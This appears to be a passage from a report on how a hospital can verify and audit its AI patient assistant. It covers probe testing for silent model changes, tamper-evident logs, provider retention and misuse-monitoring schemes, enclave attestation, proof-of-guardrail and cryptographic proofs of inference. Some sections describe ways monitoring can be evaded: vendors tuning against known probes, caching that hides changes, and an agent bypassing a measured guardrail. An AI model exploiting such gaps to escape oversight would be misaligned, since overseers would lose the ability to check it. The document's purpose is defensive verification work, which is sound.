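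The alarm threshold depends on how often the hospital tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a nightly test would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and staff would soon stop investigating them. A 0.1% rate would give about one every three years but would miss more small changes. The hospital could also require a difference to last for several nights before raising an alarm, as Chauvin and colleagues did. To set the threshold, it could first run the tests repeatedly for two weeks and measure how much the results vary when nothing is known to have changed. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* recommends fixing thresholds in advance, keeping some test cases untouched, and recording uninformative measurements separately from real differences. A night when the host was overloaded and half the probes timed out would count as uninformative.

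The threshold should apply only to the statistics. If a single probe gets a dangerous dose past the check, a pharmacist should look at it the next morning, whatever the p-value.

The hospital could run a very cheap change detector every hour, and run the 200 guardrail probes weekly, after every announced update and whenever the detector raised an alarm. Running each probe five times would take 1,000 requests, equal to half a day's normal traffic. Staff should first check that the provider's terms allow this kind of testing.

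Fixed probes also become less informative with age. The vendor might tune its software on the failures the hospital reports, and the assistant would then pass those questions but still fail similar ones. A host might store answers and reuse them for repeated questions, which would hide a change in the model. The hospital can reduce both problems by keeping some probes private and rewording others, but reworded probes need new reference answers.

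### One answer in the past

Suppose a patient complains in June that on 14 May the assistant told them to take two tablets. The hospital's probes passed on 13 and 15 May, which makes a lasting fault on the 14th less likely but doesn't rule out a brief one. The edits that disrupted Grok's behaviour in 2025 were live for less than a day. Probes that run at two in the morning are also unlikely to detect a filter that times out when the service is busy at noon.

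Testing again in June wouldn't settle the matter. If the assistant now gives the right answer, the system may have changed since May, or the patient may have received an unlikely answer from the same system. If it gives the wrong answer, the fault may have appeared later. The wording of the reply doesn't help much, because two versions of a model can both produce "take two tablets tomorrow". Even if the May tests had found that one request in six was going to a faulty server, the hospital would not know whether this patient's message had gone there.

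## Records that show what was in force

Only a record made at the time can show what the assistant told a particular patient. Suppose the assistant answered a patient on 14 May 2027. In July 2028, the patient complains that it told them to take two tablets and that they bled as a result.

The hospital first has to establish which system answered, and many institutions would struggle to do even that. Soto Valero cites a 2026 benchmark in which fewer than half of 26 systemically important banks had a central, tool-based inventory of their AI systems. 46% of the banks had had an AI-related issue or incident in the previous twelve months.

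### Working back from the complaint

The table lists what an investigator would want to know. "Hospital" means the hospital's own software can record the fact. "Provider's word" means the hospital can only save what another company reports. "No record" means the hospital has nothing to save, although a company may keep an internal record.

| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| The patient's message and the reply that went out | Hospital |
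| The full prompt that left the hospital, including retrieved passages | Hospital |
| The version and result of the hospital's dosing check | Hospital |
| Whether a clinician approved the reply | Hospital |
| Whether that clinician actually checked the dose | No record |
| Which model wrote the reply | Provider's word |
| Which weights that model name referred to on the day | Provider's word |
| Whether the provider's filter blocked the request | Provider's word |
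| The version and threshold of the provider's filter | No record |
| Any instructions the provider added | No record |
| The serving software and numerical precision | No record |

A careful hospital that runs its own orchestration layer is in this position. If the vendor runs that layer, the hospital may also have to rely on the vendor's account of the prompt and the dosing check. It may not even be able to see the reply, as was the case for care teams using the version of Epic's chatbot that hid transcripts from them.

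The reply and the approval record matter most. If a patient received the reply "take two tablets tomorrow" and no clinician had approved it, the hospital broke its promise, whichever model wrote it. The other facts help establish why this happened, whether other patients received similar advice, and whether the vendor or the provider shares the blame.

### A sample log entry

This invented entry is for the disputed answer, from an assistant that requests Claude Fable 5 with fallback turned on.

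| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 481,207 |
| Time | 2027-05-14, 12:04:31 UTC |
| Assistant release | 7.3.1 |
| Model requested | claude-fable-5 |
| Model that answered | claude-opus-5 |
| Fallback | Yes, category "biology" |
| Provider's request identifier | req-71c0…b2 |
| System prompt | Version 14 |
| Prompt hash | 9f2c…e41a |
| Passages | Missed doses v3; drug reference, April 2027 edition; taking tablets on time v1; signs of bleeding v2; travelling v1 |
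| Provider's filter | Version not supplied; blocked on first model |
| Dosing check | Version 2.6; passed in 0.3 seconds |
| Tool calls | Kidney test lookup, succeeded; send reply, succeeded |
| Reviewer | None |
| Reply hash | 03bd…77f5 |
| Previous entry's hash | c418…90de |

An investigator could learn from this record that Fable 5's classifier blocked the question, so Opus 5 answered it. The search returned five passages, but none came from the medicines policy, which defines dosing advice. The dosing check ran but did not recognise the reply as dosing advice, and the software sent it without a reviewer seeing it. Staff could then search the log for other replies with the same combination of causes.

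The hospital should write "not supplied" for the filter version instead of leaving the field empty, because an empty field could also mean that its software failed to save the value. For the same reason, the dosing check needs separate results for "passed" and "timed out".

The hashes let an investigator check whether the texts that the hospital keeps in a separate, encrypted store match those recorded earlier. If the hospital produces a prompt in 2028, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the entry from 2027. A hospital that kept only hashes could not show what its assistant had written.

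Keeping the texts apart also lets the hospital delete a patient's messages and leave the entry in place. To stop anyone from guessing a short reply and confirming it against the hash, the software can add a long random string to each text before hashing it, and delete the string along with the text.

### Hash chains and append-only logs

The patient's lawyer might reasonably ask whether someone at the hospital edited the entry after the complaint. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and h is the hash function, the software computes

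Hᵢ = h(Hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Each hash therefore depends on the current entry and, through the previous hash, on every earlier entry. Suppose someone edits entry 481,207 to replace "Reviewer: None" with a nurse's name. The entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 481,208. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute the hashes of entry 481,208 and every later entry.

A hospital that keeps its log as a hash chain can alter an old entry and recompute every later hash in minutes, because it controls the computer. The chain is convincing only if somebody else holds a copy of a recent hash. The hospital could send the latest hash and entry number every night to a timestamping service, a regulator or another hospital. If someone later edited an entry made before that deposit, the recomputed chain wouldn't match the outside copy. Staff could still rewrite entries made since the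 last deposit, so hourly deposits would leave a smaller gap than nightly ones.

Some storage services also offer an append-only mode, in which users can add records but cannot change or delete them until a set date. This mode prevents edits that the chain would only reveal. The two work well together because append-only storage depends on the storage company and whoever configured it, so the chain is a useful check if either fails.

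A simple chain is awkward in court because checking it requires all the entries, including those about other patients. A hash tree lets the hospital prove that an entry belongs to the record without showing the court anything about other patients. The software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash remains. For the proof, the hospital supplies the entry and one neighbouring hash from each level. An assistant that writes 2,000 answers a day produces 730,000 entries a year, and the proof for any one of them needs only 20 hashes.

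None of these measures ensures that an entry is true. If the software recorded a timeout as a pass, the chain would preserve the false result. The model field is copied from what the provider reported, and hashing does not make it more reliable. xAI's hand-copied history of Grok's prompts had the same weakness.

A chain also can't reveal an answer that the software never logged, because the next entry links to the one before. The hospital can look for such gaps by comparing its log with a count that someone else keeps. If the portal sent 2,000 replies on 14 May and the log has 1,960 entries for sent replies, 40 entries are missing. The provider's bill is a rougher check, since retries and tool calls add requests to the count.

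### Running the request again

Even if the hospital saved the whole prompt, it may not be able to send it to the same model again. OpenAI is retiring its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 after sixteen months, so a hospital facing a fourteen-month delay could replay only answers from the snapshot's first two months. If the snapshot is still available, the provider has probably changed the filters and serving software around it.

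Replies to the same prompt can also vary by chance. If the hospital sends the saved prompt 100 times and 12 of the replies tell the patient to take two tablets, the patient's account becomes more plausible, but the test doesn't establish which reply they received. If none of the 100 replies gives that instruction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. An assistant that writes thousands of answers a week will regularly produce answers that rare.

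Even at temperature zero, a model's answers can vary with how busy the server is. Servers save time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. If a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in that order, it loses each 0.4 to rounding and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A difference like this can change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally likely.

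In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect. They sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. That difference is harmless, but answers about a missed tablet could differ on whether to take it or skip it.

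The team then rewrote the main calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the ordinary software. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, reported an average slowdown of about 34%.

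A 2026 paper, *LLM-42*, describes a way to limit the extra computation needed to make answers repeatable. The system writes text at normal speed, then checks it with calculations in a fixed order and redoes any part that doesn't match. The extra computation is needed mainly for requests that require repeatable answers, so a hospital could use the method only for questions about medicines.

Repeatable calculation is most useful to a hospital that runs an open-weight model itself, because the hospital can keep the weights, the serving software, the random seed and perhaps one machine of the same type. A customer of a closed model depends on the provider to keep all of these, along with its old filters.

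Replay is better suited to finding a cause. A hospital with its own copy of the model could run the saved prompt 100 times unchanged and 100 times with the medicines policy added. If the model marks the answer for review far more often with the policy, its absence probably contributed to the failure. This works even if the answers vary between runs, because the test compares rates.

### Who holds the logs now

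Providers keep their own logs, mainly to detect misuse by customers. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of prompts and answers for Fable 5 and its other most capable models, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. After 30 days, the company automatically deletes the data unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Without either exception, the answer of 14 May 2027 would be deleted on 13 June, thirteen months before the complaint.

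As part of this policy, Anthropic keeps a tamper-proof log of the staff who open customers' conversations, but it describes no equivalent log of changes to its classifiers.

Many regulated companies had bought Anthropic's models under zero data retention, which means the provider stores no prompts or answers after it responds. They objected to the 30-day rule, and on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as an alternative. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can keep the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while automated systems search a rolling window of them for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. The automated systems send flags to the customer's staff, and Anthropic's employees don't need to read anything.

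Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the public beta for detecting misuse of Claude opened on 23 November, and that the customer's security team reviews flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. On Bedrock and Google-managed services, the cloud company runs the detection.

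OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* by the consultancy Convective. Convective also reports, citing OpenAI's implementation guide, that the system writes a conversation to the customer's storage only if a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it.

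| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing, with zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud host | Customer | Customer |
| What they store | Prompts and answers | Prompts and answers | Flagged or sampled prompts and answers |
| For how long | 30 days, with exceptions | Customer's own policy | 30 days |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | No conversations | An alert's category and severity |
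| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Public beta | Phased rollout |

The Stack reports that the customer controls the retention period. This could help with a late complaint, since a hospital might keep its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards data for years and still have the May conversation in 2028. Under Private Safety Processing, the hospital would probably never have had a copy from OpenAI's system, because an ordinary question about a tablet is unlikely to be flagged.

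But neither copy helps the hospital much, because its own software sent the prompt and received the answer, and could have saved both. The hospital lacks the provider's side of the exchange, which it needs to check the provider. These systems record traffic for checking the customer, and neither company's announcement mentions giving customers the version of a classifier, its threshold or any hidden instructions. Anthropic's alerts, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or responses, and they concern what the customer's users and agents did.

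Providers keep some of the missing evidence for a time. OpenAI's standard abuse logs can include prompts, responses and the outputs of its classifiers, and the company normally keeps them for up to 30 days. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for some customers whose conversations it doesn't store. If a result had no version number, the hospital still couldn't tell which classifier had produced it.

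In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia similarly describes Private Safety Processing as a way to detect misuse while preserving privacy, not as a forensic record for the customer, and notes that OpenAI has never claimed that it is one. Gogia thinks zero retention shifts the burden of keeping evidence to the customer.

Anthropic also offers an activity feed, which it keeps for six years, long enough for the 2028 complaint. Anthropic says the feed records logins, administrators' actions and configuration changes, so it could show that someone at the hospital changed a setting in May, but not that Anthropic changed a classifier. The feed records events only while the customer has the Compliance API, Anthropic's interface for audit data, switched on. A hospital that turns it on after a complaint cannot recover earlier events.

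### Evidence, privacy and cost

Storage is cheap. If a prompt and its answer take 30 kilobytes, 2,000 such pairs a day come to about 22 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Staff time costs more, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a customer who receives the alerts must employ people to read them. It also notes that Anthropic hasn't said how long the rolling window is or why 30 days is the right period.

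Privacy settings can also have technical side effects. Anthropic promises in its announcement that the new options don't change how its models behave. But *API and data retention*, also from Anthropic, states that using a customer-managed key under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards turns off structured outputs (answers in a fixed format) for its most capable models. Suppose the hospital's assistant returns each reply with a separate field for "contains a dose", and the dosing check reads that field. If the security team switched on its own key, the developers would have to redesign the check and the pharmacists would have to test it again.

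The largest drawback is the risk to patients. The 22 gigabytes would contain thousands of people's questions about their illnesses, and a thief or a curious employee could learn a great deal from them. Deleting everything after 30 days would reduce that risk, but then a patient with a real grievance could not prove it, and the hospital could not defend itself against a mistaken one.

The hospital can resolve part of this conflict by keeping different records for different periods. The message and the reply belong in the patient's medical record, where the hospital already has rules on access and retention. The log entries contain little about the patient's health, so the hospital can keep them for years. Full prompts are the hardest to handle because they contain both the patient's medicines list and the evidence of what input the model received. The hospital could keep those encrypted for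 as long as complaints usually take to arrive, and require two people to approve each decryption. Laws on logging may set a minimum period.

Keeping the records that the provider now lacks would raise little privacy concern. A list of classifier versions, with the dates and times each was in use, contains nothing about patients. Anthropic or OpenAI could delete every conversation after 30 days and keep such a list for ten years. They could also store the classifier version with each request identifier, so that in 2028 the hospital could take an identifier from its log and ask which version had checked that request.

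Someone would also have to record updates to the monitoring systems. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved challenges of these designs. If an update changes which conversations the sampling rule selects, a conversation could be missing from the hospital's storage either because nothing suspicious happened or because the rule had changed.

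## Signed proof from hardware and cryptography

The log entry for 14 May records that the dosing check passed the reply and that Opus 5 wrote it. The patient has to trust the hospital that the reply passed the check, and the hospital itself has to trust Anthropic about which model wrote it. Attestation provides stronger evidence. It is a signed statement of which program ran, and the signing key is built into the hardware, where the program's operator can't read it. Cryptographers can also prove that a particular model produced an answer, without relying on special hardware.

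### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer. As RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains, the processor encrypts the enclave's data in memory and decrypts it only for calculation, which protects both data and code even if someone has compromised the operating system. Suppose the hospital runs its dosing check in an enclave:

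1. The hospital loads the program for the check.
2. The hardware hashes the program. This hash, m, is called the measurement.
3. The program reads a draft reply x and produces a result r, such as "passed".
4. The program computes d = Hash(x, r).
5. The hardware signs m and d together with its secret key.
6. A regulator verifies the signature with the matching public key, compares m with the hash of the approved program, and recomputes d from the saved reply and result.

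The value m would not match if someone had altered the check before it ran, and d would not match if someone had edited the reply after the complaint.

The regulator needs the program's source code to know what m stands for, because they have to build the program and hash it themselves. A provider could also attest a classifier while keeping its workings secret from customers. If the measurement m covered the classifier's weights and threshold, customers would see m change whenever either one did. The hospital could then use m as the version string that Anthropic's responses currently lack.

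Someone could present an old attestation as a new one unless it contains something unique to the request. The hospital could include the log's entry number in d.

The word "attestation" also has a looser meaning. RAND notes that in AI governance software it refers to documents that record approved uses and support annual reviews. A vendor that advertises attestation may therefore be offering a form signed by a manager.

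### Proof that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to let people check that an agent's developer applied a promised guardrail. The developer can keep the agent private, but the guardrail is public. A wrapper program containing the guardrail loads first, and the hardware measures the wrapper. The wrapper then loads the agent and passes its inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail.

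The researchers ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and simulated three kinds of tampering.

| Simulated tampering | What exposed it | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Changed line of guardrail code | m did not match | 10 of 10 |
| Changed byte in the attestation | Invalid signature | 100 of 100 |
| Changed response | d did not match | 100 of 100 |

Hashes and signatures should catch every such change, so the perfect scores mainly show that the software had no obvious mistakes. The researchers did not attack the enclave itself.

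Writing responses and running the guardrails took 24.8% to 38.0% longer in the enclave than on an ordinary machine, depending on the task. Producing an attestation took about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 per hour, 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary one at about $0.01. Running it all year would cost roughly $1,700, which a hospital could easily afford.

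The guardrail itself, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in Jin and colleagues' test, and 41% of the content it flagged was safe. If the hospital's dosing check missed as much, 46 of every 100 replies with dosing advice would go out unreviewed, each with a valid attestation. The disputed reply of 14 May would also have had one, because the check ran and passed it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof of guardrail as proof of safety.

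The proof also didn't cover the two models, because neither ran in the enclave. The agent got its answers from GPT-5.1 through an outside API, and the wrapper called Llama Guard through OpenRouter. The measurement m covered the code that called the models and acted on their results, so it would have stayed the same if a host had replaced Llama Guard with a compressed version that missed more. The calling code can check that it has reached the genuine service, but not which weights the service is running. Jin and colleagues let the person checking the proof decide whether to trust those services.

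A hospital could close part of this gap by running an open-weight classifier inside the enclave. It should also make sure d covers the patient's question. In the chat version of Jin and colleagues' system, d covered only the response, so a genuine attestation for "Yes, that's fine" would not show what the person had asked.

A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and practise getting round it. The developer's private agent loads after the measurement, so m doesn't cover it, and the agent might bypass the guardrail if it could run commands inside the enclave. The researchers suggest restricting the developer's part to text that the enclave can't execute.

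### Linking an answer to an audit

Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let customers link a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that does. The provider loads encrypted weights into an enclave and the auditor loads encrypted tests, so neither has to show its material to the other. The enclave runs the tests and publishes a signed record containing the score and the hashes of the model and the audit. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that its model has the same hash. If it doesn't, the enclave stops. Otherwise, it signs a statement that links the model, the score, the prompt and the answer. *Attestable Audits* suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident, and that a hospital could do the same after a complaint.

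The prototype was far too slow for patients. It ran Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second, so a 300-token reply would take nearly three minutes. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The paper's summary puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that figure matches the cost without the enclave, and the ratio with the enclave is about 48.

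Newer graphics processors support enclaves themselves, which removes most of this slowdown. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 with and without an enclave. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected system produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second. The wait for the first token rose by 9% to 16%, or about a hundredth of a second. Providers would have to offer the attestations and give customers a way to verify the hashes.

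Schnabl and colleagues' enclave had too little memory for the full model, so they used a 4-bit version. Their protocol can prove that the 4-bit version came from the full model, and they propose that an audit of the 4-bit version could replace an audit of the full one. For guardrails, an auditor should instead test the exact version that patients will use, because compression can change how often a model refuses.

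*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to the steps that produce a model. The system runs fine-tuning, compression, evaluation or a chat session in an enclave and signs hashes of the inputs and outputs. A vendor could use it to prove that its medical assistant was fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 on a specific dataset, without revealing the dataset. A hospital that now relies on the vendor's bill of materials could then check each step. The hospital still wouldn't know whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals, unless the vendor also agreed to an attested evaluation of them.

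These attestations added at most 2.3% to the time for fine-tuning and about 5% to the time for compression. In a session of 50 questions, they accounted for 4% to 11% of the total time. For a single answer, the share was 46% to 66%, mostly because hashing the model's weights took 15 to 27 seconds. A host that kept the model loaded in protected memory could presumably hash it once and reuse the result. All these figures leave out any time the enclave itself adds, because the baseline machine already had one.

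### Weaknesses in the hardware

With attestation, the hospital trusps the company that makes the hardware instead of the company that runs the program. Researchers have broken enclaves before. Schnabl and colleagues cite leaks through side channels (indirect signs such as timing), attacks on running enclaves, and flaws in how processors address memory. The most serious consequence for evidence is a stolen signing key, which would let a thief sign statements about programs that never ran.

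Manufacturers can fix many flaws with updates. The measurement can include the firmware (the hardware's built-in software), so a customer can reject attestations from machines without the fix. Older attestations are harder to defend. If researchers discovered a flaw in 2028, a lawyer could argue that someone had used it to forge an attestation dated May 2027. Depositing the attestation's hash with an outside party on the day it was made would rule out a later forgery, but not one made at the time by someone who already knew about the flaw.

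Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude side channels and physical attacks from their security claims. Nvidia likewise excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the H100, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. These exclusions matter because the host has physical access to the machine and is often one of the companies the hospital wants to check. In the prototypes that used Nitro Enclaves, Amazon both designed the enclave and ran the computers, so the attestations could expose dishonesty by a developer or model provider but not by Amazon.

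Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that an attacker would have to break every system to forge a consistent result. But breaking any one of them could expose the secret weights.

A host that updates software and forgets to announce it is probably a greater risk to a hospital than one that tampers with memory chips. Attestation is well suited to catching unannounced updates, because the new software would have a new measurement and an honest but careless host has no reason to forge a signature.

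### Proof by calculation

A provider can also prove mathematically which model produced an answer. It first publishes a commitment to the weights W, a short string that fixes them in the way a hash does. For each answer y, it then produces a proof that

y = F(W, x, s),

where F is the model's calculation, x is the prompt and s is the seed for random choices. The customer checks the proof against the commitment and doesn't need the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also reveals nothing about them.

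These proofs used to be impractical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured *zkLLM*, a 2024 system, at 388.3 seconds for one inference with the small model Llama 2 7B. The paper also describes a much faster method, in which the server commits to all its intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only those along one path through the network. The customer can check these values in about 12 milliseconds, but a single check can miss an error outside that path.

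Two systems published in November 2026 prove the calculation for much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at several universities and companies. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its speed and cost. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other system and compares the two.

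| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Speed on one graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Work compared with ordinary use | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text measured | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
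| Time to check it | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

A Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. Proofs for all 2,000 of the hospital's daily answers would cost $128 a day and need more than two graphics processors running continuously. The proofs would take up 283 GB a day, while the prompts and answers take up 22 GB a year.

Proving only disputed answers would be more sensible. The calculation is exactly repeatable, so whoever holds the weights could produce the proof after a complaint, if the hospital had saved the prompt and seed. With a closed model, the provider would have to keep the retired weights and agree to help. The provider could not safely use Sable for this very often, because Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs, or ten days' worth at 2,000 a day, would leak a closed model's weights.

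To make the calculation repeatable, both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model slightly. On text from Wikipedia, the most likely token differed between the Sable version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original at 13.7% of positions. For FlashProve, the figure was 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Two other models converted for Sable stayed within 1.7 points of their originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but these tests don't measure refusals. The provider would also have to serve the whole-number version to patients, so the pharmacists would need to test that version rather than the original.

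Customers also have to check what a proof covers. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default proof checks only the single token that follows a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a saved reply, but by a looser standard, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. For example, "Take two tablets tomorrow, but only if your nurse agrees" could be cut to "Take two tablets tomorrow" and pass. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the point where the model stopped.

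The mathematics leaves a chance of error, which Solberg puts at about one in 2¹⁰³ for Sable. Programming mistakes are a greater worry. Anthropic's team verified FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a proof-checking language. However, Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

Even a perfect proof about the weights can fail to reveal a change to the guardrails. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a proof for either would look the same whether or not a classifier had checked the request. Such a proof would, however, have revealed Anthropic's original limit on AI development, because each way of weakening the answers would have made the calculation differ from F(W, x, s) for the customer's own prompt.

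*FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends the proof to cover a complete API response, including hidden prompts, tool calls and the rules for when an answer stops. If providers adopted something similar, they could commit to their hidden instructions and prove that they used the same ones in March and June, perhaps without publishing them.

### Signed evidence for an action

The hospital can build one kind of signed proof without the provider's help. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an agent should have no power to carry out a high-risk action itself and must first collect signed evidence that the conditions for the action are met.

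In his example, an agent tries to prescribe a controlled medicine. A separate program, the hub, gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence required. The agent then queries the patient record system, a drug-interaction service and a licence register, each of which checks one condition. Each service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't forge the answer or reuse it for another patient. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule and refuses the request unless every condition is met. It records the decision and the evidence in a tamper-evident log.

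For the hospital, the action would be sending a reply. The hub would require either a signed "no dosing advice" result from the dosing check or a signed approval from a clinician. Either signature should cover the hash of the exact reply, because otherwise the assistant could get approval for one text and send another. The hub would still require the same evidence if the hospital swapped the model behind the assistant or the provider changed it without notice.

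Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature doesn't make a statement true. If the dosing check misjudges a reply, it will sign a wrong result, and a clinician can sign without reading. Facts can also change between the signature and the action, although a short expiry time limits this. The proposal includes working demonstration software but no measurements of cost or delay, and Salfeld-Nebgen expects the extra steps to be too expensive for routine, high-volume actions. Thousands of replies a day may be close to that volume, though each would need only one or two signatures.

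### What each method establishes

The table compares how far these methods support two claims about a guardrail, that it existed and that it ran. None of them establishes the third claim, that an output matched what the hospital promised.

| Method | Guardrail existed | Guardrail ran on this request | Measured cost | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues' proof of guardrail | Yes, for the code in the enclave | Yes, for the same code | 25% to 38% slower | Amazon, and the services that run the models |
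| Schnabl and colleagues' attestable audit | Only refusals trained into the audited model | The audited model ran | About 48 times the price of a graphics processor | Hardware maker, and the auditor's choice of tests |
| PAL\*M | Only refusals trained into the model, if an attested evaluation tested them | The named model ran | 4% to 11% of a session | Intel and Nvidia |
| Mathematical proof of inference | Only what the committed weights contain | The committed weights produced the answer | 41 to 94 times the work | The proof software |
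| Salfeld-Nebgen's signed evidence | Yes, in the hub's rule | Yes, if replies can go out only through the hub | Not measured | Each signer, and whoever runs the hub |

### What a hospital can get in December 2026

RAND lists enclave products from Intel and AMD and services from Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon. A hospital can rent such a service and run its own dosing check or an open-weight model inside the enclave. Some smaller hosts do this work for the customer. In 2025, for example, Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems were selling attested access to open-weight models.

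The large companies use attestation mostly within their own products. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices, lets outsiders inspect its software, and Schnabl and colleagues took it as a model. Google's Private AI Compute checks each machine's attestation "against internal reference values", according to noze. A hospital would need reference values it could check itself. Anthropic published a design for attested inference with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025, but called it "just a sketch". FlashProve is a prototype tested on Meta's model, not on Claude. noze concludes that the proof a company can show an auditor today is still an ordinary log, which Amazon Bedrock turns off by default.

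Providers have their own reasons to go further. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that proving which version of a model is running appears technically feasible and commercially useful. Such proof would let an auditor see whether earlier test results still apply and help the provider notice if an employee or intruder had tampered with a model. Until such a service exists for the model behind its assistant, the hospital can attest its own check and its clinicians' approvals, but it has only Anthropic's word that the model its log names, Opus 5, is the one that ran.

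## Contracts, regulation and who answers for a change

The patient who received the reply of 14 May 2027 will complain to the hospital, not to Anthropic, because the hospital made the promise about dosing advice and chose the assistant, and the patient has no contract with the companies behind it. A court might make one of those companies share the cost, but the hospital would have to show what the company had changed, and most of the evidence would be in the company's records.

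*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) discusses a case in which Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot. In 2022, the chatbot told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's website ruled this out. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but they would probably also reject a hospital's attempt to blame a provider's new classifier.

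There is good reason to hold the institution responsible, because it decides whether to use the assistant, how many replies a clinician reads and when to switch it off. If whoever made the change were responsible instead, an injured patient would have to find out which of several companies had altered what. But the institution then pays for changes it could neither see nor prevent. It can try to recover the money through its contracts, but suppliers of commercial software commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If a hospital pays its vendor $60,000 a year and owes a patient $500,000, a cap of one year's fees would leave the hospital to pay $440,000 itself.

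### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as assessing credit or assisting judges, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The hospital's assistant could be high-risk for the second reason, because software that tells patients how much medicine to take may well count as a medical device.

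These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates that law to 27 July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products. The disputed reply of May 2027 would come before both dates. Most systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to describe their changes as minor.

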